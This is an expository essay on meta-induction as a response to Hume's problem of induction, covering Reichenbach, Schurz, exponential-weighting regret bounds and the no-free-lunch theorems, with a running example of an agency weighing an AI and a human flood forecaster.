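# Meta-induction and track-record arguments for trusting one learning method over another

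## Why past success needs an argument before it can justify trust

Meta-induction is a way of deciding whose predictions to rely on by comparing how well the available methods have predicted so far and giving more weight to the ones that have done better. In *The Impact of Meta-Induction*, the philosopher Gerhard Schurz (2021) presents it as a solution to the problem of induction, which David Hume raised in the eighteenth century, and bases it on theorems from machine learning. The underlying idea is much older, since people already choose between doctors, weather services and computer models by their track records, meaning their scored past predictions or results, and expect those with better records to keep doing better.

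Suppose a relief agency decides every week whether to move its supplies out of a river valley, using forecasts from an AI and a human. This week the AI puts the chance of a flood at 20%, and the human puts it at 70%. Over the past hundred weeks, the AI's forecasts have usually been closer to what happened. Most people would lean towards the AI because of this record. But the record covers only past weeks, so they need an argument for why it should count in favor of the AI's forecast this week.

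Even if good records have usually lasted, that is also a fact about the past. Expecting good records to keep lasting needs an argument, just as expecting a successful method to keep succeeding does.

### Hume's problem

In Hume's example, people expect a piece of bread to nourish them because similar-looking bread always has. Henderson, in *The Problem of Induction*, reconstructs Hume's argument as a dilemma. The step from past bread to future bread seems to rest on a principle of uniformity, which holds that unobserved cases resemble observed ones. A demonstrative argument, like a proof in geometry, cannot establish this principle, because such arguments only prove things whose denial is a contradiction, and Hume pointed out that it "implies no contradiction that the course of nature may change". An argument from experience cannot establish it either, because any argument from observed cases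 to unobserved ones already assumes the principle.

Even the weaker conclusion that the AI forecaster will *probably* be closer this week also requires induction, because the agency has to assume that the frequency from the past hundred weeks applies to this one.

Hume concluded that custom leads people to infer the future from the past, and that reason cannot do this. He did not want people to stop making such inferences, and he did not think they could. Schurz finds this account unsatisfying because superstition also rests on habit, so Hume's answer gives no grounds for trusting scientific methods more.

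Perhaps the circle is harmless? Induction has worked well so far, after all, and an argument that uses induction to support induction at least hangs together. Salmon (1957), in *Should We Attempt to Justify Induction?*, showed why this is not enough. Consider counter-induction, the rule of predicting the opposite of what has mostly happened. In an example from Salmon, in *The Problem of Induction*, most Italians whom someone has met so far have dark eyes. Induction predicts that the next one will too, and counter-induction predicts light eyes. Each rule can now vouch for itself:

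- Induction has mostly succeeded so far. Therefore, by induction, it will succeed next time.
- Counter-induction has mostly failed so far. Therefore, by counter-induction, it will succeed next time.

Both premises are true, and each argument follows its own rule correctly. But the rules give opposite predictions from the same evidence, so they cannot both succeed. An agency that reasoned counter-inductively would take the AI forecaster's hundred good weeks as a sign that it was about to start doing badly, and would follow the human.

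Salmon was answering the philosopher Max Black, who had defended self-supporting arguments by pointing out that their conclusion does not appear among their premises. Salmon accepted this but objected that such arguments are "rule-circular", meaning that their premises count as evidence only for someone who already accepts the rule in dispute. Black could answer that we have independent reasons to reject counter-induction. But then a self-supporting argument can only help a rule that we already have some reason to accept, and Black himself did not offer such arguments as an answer to Hume.

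We also can't dismiss counter-induction in advance as a rule that never works. Schurz gives the sequence 0, 1, 0, 1 and so on, with a simple inductive rule that predicts 1 if at least half of the events so far were 1s, and 0 otherwise. Before any events are observed, the rule predicts 1, but the first event is 0. It then predicts 0, but the next event is 1. Half of the events are now 1s, so it predicts 1, but the next event is 0. The rule is wrong every time, so a counter-inductive rule that predicts the opposite is right every time. A more sophisticated inductive rule would predict the alternation, but that only shows that inductive rules differ, and that which of them does well depends on the world.

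### Reliability and optimality

Hume's argument rules out a proof that induction is *reliable*, meaning successful more often than chance or than some set threshold. Reliability depends on how the world will go, and nobody can establish that beforehand without circularity.

A property weaker than reliability may still be enough to act on. A method is *optimal* if it is at least as successful as every rival, up to a shortfall that shrinks over time, even if all of them do badly. Suppose the AI forecaster calls floods correctly in 40% of weeks and the human in 30%. Someone who had to follow one of them throughout would do best to follow the AI, even though it is unreliable and a coin toss would do better than either. Optimality depends on which methods are available, so the AI would no longer be optimal if the agency could also use the coin.

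The philosopher of science Hans Reichenbach built a defence of induction on this distinction in the 1930s. In *The Pragmatic Justification of Induction*, he accepts that no one can prove that an induction will succeed, but says that Hume "demanded too much" in asking for such a proof. He compares our position to that of a physician with a gravely ill patient. The physician does not know whether an operation will save the man, but does know that "if there is any remedy, it is an operation", and that is reason enough to operate. Reichenbach admits that the example illustrates only the form of the reasoning, because the physician's knowledge comes from induction, so he still needed a proof for induction itself that did not rely on induction.

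His proof concerns frequencies. Briesen, in *In Defence of Science*, explains it with death cap mushrooms. If 800 of 1,000 people who ate one died, the observed frequency of death is 0.8. Reichenbach's "straight rule" takes the frequency observed so far as the long-run frequency and revises the estimate as cases come in. The long-run frequency exists only if the observed one eventually settles, staying within any margin of some fixed value, however small the margin. For Reichenbach, a uniform world is one in which such limits exist. In Briesen's reconstruction the argument then runs:

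1. Either the world is uniform, and frequencies have limits, or it is not.
2. If it is uniform, the straight rule will find those limits in the long run.
3. If it is not uniform, no method of prediction will succeed, inductive or otherwise.
4. So induction does no worse than any alternative, and may do better.

Several objections weaken this argument but don't refute it. After any finite number of cases, the observed frequency may still be far from its limit, so the rule offers no assurance about next week. Countless other rules also converge on the limit, such as any rule that adds to the observed frequency a correction that shrinks to zero. Briesen adds that in a disorderly world it might be wiser to make no predictions, since that at least avoids false beliefs. He thinks the reply has to be the practical one that people need to make predictions to survive.

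The decisive objection is to step 3. In a world where the frequency of death after eating death caps never settles, no one could find the long-run frequency, because there is none, but a clairvoyant could still foretell who will die. The clairvoyant can also beat induction in a uniform world. The tosses of a fair coin have a limiting frequency of one half, and an inductivist using the straight rule will find it, but will still be right only half the time when betting on each toss, while the clairvoyant is right every time. The objection works even if there are no clairvoyants, because the claim was that induction does at least as well as any method could, and one conceivable exception refutes that.

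Reichenbach replied that a clairvoyant who keeps succeeding produces a regular series of successes, which an inductivist could notice and project forward. This is true, but Sterkenburg points out in *The Meta-Inductive Justification of Induction* that the reply applies the inductive rule at two levels at once, to events and to other people's methods, and that Reichenbach never showed how success at one level would rescue the claim about the other.

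### From events to methods

Schurz builds on Reichenbach by distinguishing *object-induction*, which projects observed patterns in events onto future events, from *meta-induction*, which applies induction to methods and relies on them in proportion to their past success. A flood forecaster who studies rainfall and river levels practises object-induction, while the agency that studies its forecasters' records practises meta-induction.

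The change of level solves the problem of the clairvoyant, because if the agency could see both the clairvoyant's record and this week's forecast, it would soon rely on the clairvoyant. The change also avoids a more general result by the philosopher Hilary Putnam. For any method that is not clairvoyant, one can construct a sequence of events on which it always fails, by working out what it will predict at each step and having the opposite happen. Some other method will predict the same sequence perfectly, so no such method can be optimal among all possible methods. But Schurz observes that the construction works only against a method that has no access to its successful rival, because a meta-inductivist who can see the rival can copy it.

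Schurz therefore claims optimality only among accessible methods, those whose past success and current prediction the user can see. He argues that this restriction does no harm, since a method nobody can consult cannot inform anyone's choice. That seems right about the choice, but it means the result can only be as good as the available methods, which Schurz also accepts.

Schurz's case has two steps. The first is mathematical. Following past success is risky because the best method so far may do badly in the next round, and it is not obvious that such losses stay small. Schurz draws on theorems showing that, with a suitable weighting of the methods, the average shortfall behind the best of them shrinks towards zero, whatever events occur. The proof assumes nothing about uniformity, so it avoids Hume's circle. The second step is empirical. So far, object-inductive methods have done significantly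 better than the non-inductive methods that people could consult, so meta-induction favours object-induction for the future. Critics dispute how much this second step establishes.

The agency's problem has the same structure, though neither of its forecasters is a clairvoyant. The theorems give the agency a reason to be guided by track records, and the record over the hundred weeks favours the AI. Together, these justify a policy of weighting the forecasters by their records. Over many weeks, an agency that does this properly will not fall far behind the better forecaster, however the river behaves. The theorems do not establish that the AI will be closer *this* week.

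### The prediction game

Schurz formalizes this with a *prediction game*: in each round, methods predict, the outcome is revealed, and each prediction is scored. The *pool* is the set of methods whose predictions and records the meta-inductivist can see. Here the pool contains the AI forecaster and the human forecaster, and each week is a round. Nothing else is fixed, so the outcomes may follow a pattern, vary at random, or go against a particular forecaster every time.

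The outcome in week t is yₜ, which is 1 for a flood and 0 for none, and forecaster i's stated probability of a flood is pₜ(i). The *loss* is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how bad the forecast was. The simplest choice is the distance between forecast and outcome, |pₜ(i) − yₜ|. Forecaster i's total loss after n weeks, Lₙ(i), is the sum of the weekly losses. The loss rate is Lₙ(i)/n, and the *success rate* is 1 − Lₙ(i)/n.

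Suppose the agency starts out by averaging the two forecasts. Four invented weeks might go like this:

| Week | Outcome | AI forecast | AI loss | Human forecast | Human loss | Agency's average | Agency's loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
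| Total | | | 0.8 | | 1.3 | | 1.05 |

The AI's success rate is 1 − 0.8/4, or 80%, and the human's is 67.5%. The agency's *regret* is how much more loss it has suffered than the best single method in the pool, seen in hindsight:

Rₙ = Lₙ(agency) − the smallest Lₙ(i) in the pool

Here the regret is 1.05 − 0.8 = 0.25, or about 0.06 a week. A way of combining forecasts is optimal if its regret per week, Rₙ/n, stays below some bound that shrinks to zero as n grows, whatever the sequence of outcomes. A method can have low regret and still have high loss. If the agency and both forecasters all lost 0.6 every week, the agency's regret would be zero, but its forecasts would still be poor.

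The choice of loss also matters. Sterkenburg notes that using the simple distance between forecast and outcome rewards exaggeration. A forecaster who believes that the chance of a flood is 70% expects a loss of 0.42 from saying so, but only 0.3 from announcing 100%. Squaring the distance removes this incentive, because the honest forecast then has an expected loss of 0.21, while the exaggerated one still has 0.3. Another common measure, the logarithmic loss, has no upper limit, so a forecaster who gives a flood no chance at all suffers an infinite loss if the flood happens.

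The agency can rely on its hundred weeks of records only if four conditions hold. Both forecasters must belong to a shared pool, so that the agency can see their forecasts and compare their records on the same weeks. Those past weeks must be relevant to this one, which they would not be if, say, a new dam had since changed how the river floods. The agency must be able to trust the scoring, which means finding out what happened without relying on either forecaster's account. And the loss in any single week must be bounded, because a long run of small advantages cannot make up for one flood that ends the agency's work.

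## How weighting methods by past success guarantees near-best results

The agency still needs a rule for turning its forecasters' records into its own forecast. The simplest rule is *imitate-the-best*, which copies whichever forecaster has the best record so far. It often works well, but on some sequences of outcomes it does much worse than every forecaster it copies.

### How imitate-the-best fails

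Suppose two forecasters, A and B, take turns at having good and bad weeks. The agency copies the one with the lower total loss so far, and copies A when they are level. De Rooij, van Erven and colleagues (2013), in *Follow the Leader If You Can, Hedge If You Must*, use these losses to show what can go wrong:

| Week | A's total loss beforehand | B's total loss beforehand | Agency copies | A's loss | B's loss | Agency's loss |
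|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | A | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0 | B | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 1 | A | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 4 | 1.5 | 1 | B | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 1.5 | 2 | A | 1 | 0 | 1 |

After five weeks A has lost 2.5, B has lost 2, and the agency has lost 4.5. The agency always switches to a forecaster just before that forecaster's bad week. If the pattern continues, its regret stays at 0.5 a week.

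This can happen without anyone intending it, but it also happens if A and B are *deceivers*, methods that predict well until someone relies on them and then predict badly. In *Metainduction*, Schurz (2020) describes a simulation in which each deceiver predicts incorrectly whenever imitate-the-best favours it, and correctly otherwise. His real-world example is the stock market in a bubble.

Imitate-the-best does well when one method eventually keeps the lead. De Rooij and colleagues show that its regret is at most the number of times the lead changes. If the losses in different rounds are independent draws from a fixed distribution, and one method has the lowest average loss, then the lead almost certainly changes only a finite number of times, so the total regret stays below some constant.

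A more cautious copying rule, such as switching only when the gap exceeds five points, doesn't solve the problem. Hartline (2026), in *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms*, gives a short proof that covers every rule that picks one method per round without using chance. Anyone who knows the rule can predict its next pick. If the picked method loses 1 in each round and all the others lose 0, the agency loses 1 in every round. But at least one method is picked in no more than half of the rounds, so that method loses at most half as much. The agency's average regret is therefore at least 0.5.

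### Why averaging helps

The agency can avoid this trap by averaging the forecasts. In the five weeks above, a forecast halfway between A and B would have lost at most 0.25 in the first week and 0.5 in each of the others, for a total of at most 2.25, which is 0.25 more than B lost. A weighted average can do badly in a given week only if the forecasters with most of the weight also do badly, which worsens the records against which the agency measures its regret.

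This argument needs the loss to be *convex*, which means that the loss of an averaged forecast is never greater than the average of the separate losses. For two forecasts p and q, an outcome y and any weight w between 0 and 1:

loss(w·p + (1 − w)·q, y) ≤ w·loss(p, y) + (1 − w)·loss(q, y)

If the flood in the opening example happens, the forecasts of 20% and 70% have squared losses of 0.64 and 0.09, which average 0.365. The averaged forecast, 45%, has a squared loss of about 0.30. If the loss is simply the distance between forecast and outcome, the averaged forecast's loss equals the average loss, which is also enough. But if a forecast scores 0 when it is on the correct side of 50% and 1 otherwise, the two forecasts lose 1 and 0, which average 0.5, while the averaged forecast loses 1. This score is not convex, so the averaged forecast can lose more than the forecasts do on average.

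Equal averaging has its own weakness. Suppose that the AI loses 0.1 every week and the human 0.3, using the simple distance. An equal average loses 0.2, so the agency's regret is 0.1 a week forever. Weighting the forecasters by their success rates of 90% and 70% gives the AI 56% of the weight, which only lowers the regret to almost 0.09 a week. Schurz explains that success-rate weighting can't be optimal because it never stops giving weight to methods that do worse than the agency. A good rule has to shrink the weight of such methods towards zero, but not so abruptly that it turns back into imitate-the-best.

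### Exponential weighting

*Exponential weighting* averages the methods' predictions with weights that fall exponentially in their accumulated loss. For a pool of m methods, it works like this:

1. Give every method a weight of 1.
2. In each round, multiply each method's forecast by its weight, add up the results, and divide by the total weight. This is the agency's forecast.
3. When the outcome is known, multiply each method's weight by e^(−η × its loss), where e is about 2.718 and η (eta) is a positive number called the *learning rate*.
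4. Go back to step 2 with the new weights.

After n rounds, method i has the weight e^(−η·Lₙ(i)), where Lₙ(i) is its total loss and η is the learning rate. For a given learning rate, the ratio between two methods' weights depends only on the difference between their total losses. With a learning rate of 0.5, a method that is 2 points behind the leader has 37% of the leader's weight, and one that is 10 points behind has less than 1%. A learning rate near zero weights the methods almost equally, while a very large one puts almost all the weight on the leader, as imitate-the-best does.

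In the four invented weeks of the previous section, with a learning rate of 1.18, the AI's share of the weight starts at 50% and rises to 59%, 67% and then 72%. The agency's total loss is 1.06, slightly more than the 1.05 from equal averaging, because the human forecast better in the fourth week, when the AI's share was largest. Any guarantee has to allow for this kind of bad luck.

### The proof

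Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi (2006), in *Prediction, Learning, and Games*, prove the guarantee by tracking the total weight of all the methods. This total falls whenever the agency suffers a loss, so if the agency has lost a lot, the total is small. The best method's weight is part of the total, so it must be small too, which means that even the best method has lost a lot.

We assume the agency knows the number of rounds n in advance and keeps η fixed. Wₜ is the total weight after t rounds, so W₀ = m, and L* is the smallest total loss of any method after n rounds.

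The first step finds how small the total weight can get. It can't be smaller than the weight of the best method alone, so Wₙ ≥ e^(−η·L*). Taking logarithms gives:

ln Wₙ ≥ −η·L*

The second step is to find how much the total weight must fall in a single round. The round multiplies each method's weight by e^(−η × its loss), so it multiplies the total by the weighted average of these factors. If every method had the same loss, the average factor would be exactly e^(−η × that loss). When the losses differ, the average factor is larger than e^(−η × average loss) because the exponential curve bends. For losses between 0 and 1, Hoeffding's lemma, a standard inequality in probability theory, shows that the average factor is at most e^(η²/8) times e^(−η × average loss).

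For example, suppose η is 0.4 and two equally weighted methods lose 0 and 1. The factors are 1 and 0.670, which average 0.835. The average loss is 0.5, and e^(−0.4 × 0.5) is 0.819. The ratio of 0.835 to 0.819 is about 1.02, almost equal to the lemma's upper bound of e^(0.4²/8).

In logarithms, the lemma gives:

ln Wₜ − ln Wₜ₋₁ ≤ −η × (weighted average of the methods' losses) + η²/8

Because the loss is convex, the agency's own loss is at most that weighted average, so the inequality still holds when the agency's loss replaces the average.

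The third step adds up all n rounds, starting from ln W₀ = ln m:

ln Wₙ ≤ ln m − η·Lₙ(agency) + n·η²/8

Putting this together with the first step and dividing by η gives a limit on the regret:

Lₙ(agency) − L* ≤ (ln m)/η + n·η/8

The last step chooses η. The first term on the right is the cost of learning too slowly which method is best, and it shrinks as η grows. The second is the cost of reacting too strongly to each round, and it grows with η. The sum is smallest when the two are equal, at η = √(8 ln m / n). The total regret is then at most √(n·ln m / 2), and dividing by n gives the average regret:

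average regret ≤ √(ln m / 2n)

The proof assumes nothing about how the outcomes arise, and needs only a loss that is convex and lies between 0 and 1. The limit depends on the number of methods only through its logarithm, so going from 2 methods to 1,000 makes it only about 3.2 times as large. This limit is a big improvement on the one for the first weighting that Schurz proposed. That weighting makes each method's weight proportional to the agency's regret towards it, and ignores methods that have done worse than the agency. Sterkenburg gives the guarantee for Schurz's weighting as √(m/n), for m methods and n rounds. With 1,000 methods and 1,000 rounds, that equals 1, which rules out nothing, while the limit for exponential weighting is 0.06.

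### How close to the best possible this is

No rule can improve on √(ln m / 2n) in general. Suppose the outcomes are tosses of a fair coin and every method guesses at random. No rule for combining the guesses will be right more than half the time on average. But with 1,000 guessers and 1,000 tosses, the luckiest guesser will typically get about 550 right. Because regret counts the best performer's luck as well as its skill, the agency will have a regret of about 50, close to the limit of 59, even though it made no avoidable mistakes.

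Slightly better results are possible for small pools, and mathematicians are still working out the exact optimum. One approach is to study how an adversary would cause the most regret. One adversary strategy, the subject of a well-known conjecture, ranks the methods by their records and then, with equal chances, advances either those in odd-numbered places or those in even-numbered places. This keeps reshuffling the ranking, much like the changing leader that defeats imitate-the-best. Calder and Drenska (2026), in *On prediction from expert advice with more than five experts*, completed the proof that this strategy is optimal only for up to four methods. They showed that for six or more, no adversary strategy that always splits the ranking in the same way is optimal. They also found that when one method is far ahead, the agency's optimal strategy gives each of the others a weight that falls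 exponentially with the size of the gap, so exponential weighting has the right general form in that situation.

### When the number of rounds is not known

The agency doesn't know how many weeks it will be making forecasts. It can deal with this by lowering the learning rate as it goes, using η = √(8 ln m / (n + 1)) for the forecast that follows round n. Schurz (2024), in *Meta-inductive Justification of Inductive Generalizations*, states the resulting guarantee, which holds after every round:

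average regret ≤ 1.77·√(ln m / n)

Schurz gets the figure of 1.77 by simplifying a theorem from Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi. The bound in that theorem has two terms, √(2 ln m / n) and √(ln m / 8)/n. The second shrinks much faster than the first, but Schurz replaces it with a larger term that shrinks at the same rate as the first, so that he can combine the two.

Suppose again that the AI loses 0.1 every week and the human 0.3. After 50 weeks the AI has lost 5 and the human 15. The learning rate for the next forecast is √(8 ln 2 / 51), or about 0.33. The AI's weight is therefore e^(0.33 × 10), or about 27, times the human's, which is about 96% of the total.

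Yet Schurz's guarantee is only that the agency's average regret is at most 0.21, which is wider than the gap of 0.2 between the two forecasters. An agency that had followed the human every week would have had a regret of 0.2, so a limit of 0.21 doesn't rule out even that. Part of the problem is the rounding, and part is the choice of learning rate. Harvey, Liaw and colleagues (2020), in *Optimal anytime regret with two experts*, report a better guarantee for exponential weighting with differently chosen learning rates, and also found the best guarantee that any rule can offer for two methods when nobody knows the number of rounds. These are the limits on average regret for two methods:

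| Guarantee | 50 rounds | 100 rounds | 1,000 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schurz's simplified version | 0.21 | 0.15 | 0.047 |
| The same theorem before rounding | 0.17 | 0.12 | 0.038 |
| Exponential weighting with better learning rates | 0.12 | 0.083 | 0.026 |
| Best possible without knowing the number of rounds | 0.092 | 0.065 | 0.021 |
| Exponential weighting when the number of rounds is known | 0.083 | 0.059 | 0.019 |

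Even before rounding, the theorem guarantees a better result than the human's over 50 weeks. Only the last two rows rule out a regret of 0.1, which equal averaging would give. With Schurz's version, the agency has to wait much longer, because the limit is still 0.047 after 1,000 weeks, or about 19 years.

The agency's regret in this example is far smaller than any of these limits. Over the 50 weeks its total loss is about 6.3, against 5 for the AI, so its average regret is less than 0.03. The weights shifted quickly toward the AI because it was better every week. The guarantee is weak because it also has to cover sequences in which the lead keeps changing, and the agency can't rule out in advance that it faces one.

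The AI's 96% weight only determines how the agency combines the two forecasts. It is not the probability that the AI is the better forecaster, or that it will be closer next week, since doubling the learning rate would raise it to 99.9% on the same record. Suppose the two forecasters swap after week 50, so that the AI now loses 0.3 a week and the human 0.1. In week 51 the agency's loss jumps from about 0.11 to 0.29, because it is still relying almost entirely on the AI. Its weights then shift gradually toward the human. By week 100 both forecasters have lost 20 in total and the agency about 19, so the guarantee held even though the weights did not predict the change.

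The limit is also tighter when one of the methods is very good. Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi show that if the agency knows the best method's total loss, L*, in advance, it can choose η so that its total regret is at most √(2·L*·ln m) + ln m. With L* = 5 and two methods, the limit is 3.3 over 50 weeks, or 0.067 a week. If the best method has no loss, the limit is ln m.

### The Bayesian special case

With the logarithmic loss, exponential weighting becomes ordinary Bayesian updating, and its guarantee improves. A forecaster who gave probability q to what happened has a logarithmic loss of −ln q. With a learning rate of 1, step 3 multiplies the forecaster's weight by e^(ln q), which is q. This is Bayes' rule, with each forecaster as a hypothesis and all of them equally probable at the start. If the AI gives the flood a 20% chance, the human gives it 70% and the flood happens, the AI's share of the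 weight falls from 50% to 0.2/(0.2 + 0.7), or 22%.

Sterkenburg gives a proof that takes only a few lines. Multiply together the probabilities that forecaster i gave to the actual outcomes, and call the result Pᵢ. The forecaster's total loss is then −ln Pᵢ. The agency's forecasts give the whole sequence a probability equal to the average of all the Pᵢ, and this average is at least Pᵢ/m for every forecaster, since none of the terms is negative. Therefore:

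Lₙ(agency) ≤ −ln(Pᵢ/m) = Lₙ(i) + ln m

The total regret never exceeds ln m, however long the game goes on, so the average regret is at most (ln m)/n. For two forecasters, the total is at most 0.69, or at most 0.014 a week over 50 weeks. These figures are in units of logarithmic loss, so they aren't directly comparable with those in the table.

The improvement comes from the second step of the earlier proof. With the logarithmic loss, the fall in the logarithm of the total weight exactly equals the agency's loss, so the extra η²/8 per round disappears. *Mixable* losses are those for which some way of combining the forecasts removes this extra term. *Adaptive Bayesian Online Learning via Expert Aggregation* (2026) explains that for these losses, the guarantee doesn't require the agency to know the number of rounds. The squared distance is mixable, unlike the simple distance. An agency that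 scores its forecasters by squared distance therefore gets the faster guarantee as well as honest forecasts, although it has to combine the forecasts by a slightly different formula from a weighted average.

Bayesians usually read the final weights as the probabilities that the hypotheses are true. The guarantee doesn't depend on that reading, and it holds even if every forecaster in the pool is wrong about how the river works.

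### When the choice is yes or no

The agency can average two forecasts, but it may have to choose between moving its supplies and leaving them where they are. If a right decision has a loss of 0 and a wrong one a loss of 1, no rule that chooses without randomness can be optimal. Schurz proves this with a pool of two methods, one that always predicts a flood and one that never does. For any such rule, some sequence of outcomes makes it wrong every time, while one of the two methods is right at least half the time.

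One solution is to choose at random. If forecasters with 64% of the weight advise moving the supplies, the agency moves them with 64% probability. Its expected loss is then the weighted average of the forecasters' losses, so the earlier guarantee applies to the expected regret even if the loss is not convex. In *How to Use Expert Advice*, Cesa-Bianchi, Freund and colleagues judged yes-or-no predictions by their expected number of mistakes on an arbitrary sequence.

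The guarantee for random choices requires the outcome to be independent of the agency's draw. An opponent may know that the probability is 64%, but must not see the decision before determining the outcome. Harvey and colleagues note that an opponent who sees it can easily force a regret that grows in proportion to the number of rounds. The condition holds when the outcome depends on a river, which doesn't respond to where the agency keeps its supplies, but it may fail when the outcome depends on thieves who watch the trucks. Schurz considers this restriction a serious drawback, because an answer to Hume should also cover worlds where events are arranged to deceive us.

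His alternative is a collective of meta-inductivists. If 64% of the weight is on a flood, then about 64% of the members predict a flood and the rest predict none. Their average success is close to that of a single forecaster who could announce 64%, and the small rounding error shrinks as the collective grows. This requires no independence assumption, and if the members share their gains, each gets the average result. Sterkenburg finds the collective less general and less elegant than letting a single meta-inductivist give probabilities. The collective's average is also useful in practice only when the decision can be divided. An agency with a hundred depots can move 64 of them, but an agency with one depot doesn't have that option.

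Another rule needs neither chance nor a collective, but its guarantee is weaker. If one method is perfect, the agency can follow the majority and drop every method that makes a mistake. Each mistake by the agency then removes at least half of the remaining methods, so with 1,000 methods it makes at most nine. If no method is perfect, the agency can instead halve the weight of each method that was wrong and follow the side with more weight. Its mistakes are then at most about 2.4 × (the best method's mistakes + log₂ m). Reducing the weights more gently brings the multiplier closer to 2 but never below it. In *Adaptive algorithms for meta-induction*, Ortner writes that the right reduction makes this rule's regret as small as that of averaging, up to a constant factor. That can't be correct for a rule that works without chance, because Schurz's example with the two constant methods applies to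 it too.

### Which methods exponential weighting dominates

In Schurz's sense, one method *dominates* another if its long-run success is at least as high on every sequence and higher on some. Exponential weighting dominates every method that ignores how others have done, such as a forecaster who only studies rainfall. In the long run it does at least as well as any such method in its pool, and in some worlds another member of the pool outperforms that method, so exponential weighting does too. It also dominates every non-optimal rule for using other methods, including imitate-the-best, every other rule that copies one favourite at a time, and weighting by success rates.

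It doesn't dominate every other method, since other regret-based weightings are also optimal in the long run and differ mainly in the short run. In simulations by Schurz and Paul Thorn, exponential weighting was better at avoiding large regrets, while Schurz's original weighting dropped poor methods faster and did better on regular sequences. De Rooij and colleagues designed FlipFlop, which alternates between imitate-the-best and a version of exponential weighting. Its regret is never more than a constant factor above that of imitate-the-best, and its worst-case guarantee is of the same order as that of exponential weighting.

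A method that is dominated in the long run can still win for a while, or even forever if it happens to suit the world. In the 50-week example, an agency that copied the AI from the first week would have lost 5 instead of 6.3. Schurz argues for exponential weighting on the grounds that nobody can know beforehand which method to copy.

### Why the pool still matters

Forecasts can be poor even when regret is low, so the theorem does not guarantee that any method in the pool is good. Ortner remarks that such guarantees are less about learning than about keeping track of the best expert. The proof supports this, because it uses only the methods' losses and not the pattern of the events.

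The standard of comparison is also the best *single* method over the whole period. If the AI is better in the dry season and the human in the wet season, an agency could do well by this standard and still do much worse than one that switched at the right times. *Adaptive Bayesian Online Learning via Expert Aggregation* describes a modified update called fixed share, which gives a guarantee against the best sequence of methods with a limited number of switches, though the allowance for regret grows with that number. The basic theorem also assumes that the loss in any one round is at most 1 and that the pool of methods is fixed and finite, though Schurz notes that it extends to growing pools. It takes the methods' losses as they occurred, including any that a method suffered because the agency relied on it.

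The guarantee weakens only slightly as the pool grows, so an agency with mediocre forecasters has good reason to look for more. If the agency knows in advance that there will be 1,000 weekly rounds, going from 2 forecasters to 1,000 raises the limit on its average regret from 0.019 to 0.059. A single newcomer that loses 0.1 a week less than the best existing forecaster would more than make up for that increase.

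## The no-free-lunch theorems and whether they undercut the guarantee

The guarantee for exponential weighting holds on every sequence of outcomes, but the *no-free-lunch theorems* in machine learning seem to make it worthless. According to these theorems, all learning methods do equally well when their performance is averaged evenly over all possible worlds. The agency could then follow the forecaster with the worse record and, on average, do just as well. Schurz (2016), in *No Free Lunch Theorem, Inductive Skepticism, and the Optimality of Meta-Induction*, calls the no-free-lunch theorem a "radicalized version of Hume's induction skepticism". It is more radical because Hume argued only that nobody can show induction to be better than its rivals, whereas the theorem appears to show that it isn't better.

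### What the theorem states

The best-known version comes from David Wolpert, now at the Santa Fe Institute. Wolpert (1996), in *The Lack of a Priori Distinctions Between Learning Algorithms*, considers algorithms that learn from examples. Wolpert (2021), in *The Implications of the No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Meta-induction*, restates the setting and applies it to Schurz's work:

- There is a finite set of inputs and a finite set of outputs.
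- An unknown target f assigns an output to every input.
- A learning algorithm sees m examples and forms a hypothesis about the other inputs.
- The cost C is the hypothesis's average loss on inputs that were not among the examples.

For a certain class of losses, which includes scoring 0 for a right answer and 1 for a wrong one, the theorem concerns this sum over all possible targets:

Σ_f P(C = c | f, m)

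For every possible cost c, the probability of c summed over all targets is the same for every learning algorithm. So if all targets are equally probable, every algorithm has the same chance of any given cost. The cost excludes performance on the training examples, because an algorithm could do well on those by memorizing them. The theorem doesn't cover clairvoyants, because it assumes that an algorithm can learn about the target only through the examples.

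In the agency's case, the inputs are weeks, the outputs are 1 for a flood and 0 for none, and the target is the whole sequence of outcomes.

In *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026) give a version of the no-free-lunch theorem that takes only counting to prove. With n inputs, k possible outputs and m observations, exactly kⁿ⁻ᵐ targets fit the observations. At any unseen input, each of the k outputs occurs in kⁿ⁻ᵐ⁻¹ of those targets, so the observations favour no answer over any other.

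The smallest interesting case is the eight binary sequences of length three. Suppose one rule predicts that the third bit will be the same as the second, and another predicts the opposite:

| First two bits | "Same again" predicts | "Opposite" predicts | Right if the third bit is 0 | Right if the third bit is 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 00 | 0 | 1 | Same again | Opposite |
| 01 | 1 | 0 | Opposite | Same again |
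| 10 | 0 | 1 | Same again | Opposite |
| 11 | 1 | 0 | Opposite | Same again |

Whatever the first two bits are, each rule is right in one of the two continuations, so each is right in four of the eight sequences. The result also holds for rules that predict all three bits in turn. Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, count 128 such rules. Each makes no mistakes on one sequence, one mistake on three, two mistakes on three, and three mistakes on one.

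### How the result depends on the loss

Wolpert's theorem is a strong version because under it, all algorithms have the same distribution of losses, not just the same average loss. It requires a *homogeneous* loss, meaning that the number of outcomes that produce a given loss is the same whatever the algorithm predicts. Right-or-wrong scoring meets this condition, but scores for graded forecasts generally don't. For example, if the loss is the distance between the forecast and an outcome of 0 or 1, a forecast of 0.5 always loses 0.5, while a forecast of 1 loses either 0 or 1.

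The weak version requires only that every forecast have the same average loss across the possible outcomes. For a forecast p of a binary outcome, the two possible losses are p and 1 − p, which always average 0.5. In *Meta-induction as a solution to the no free lunch theorem*, Schurz (2023) considers this version more relevant, because a homogeneous loss must assign the same loss to forecasts of 0.9 and 0.1 when the outcome is 1.

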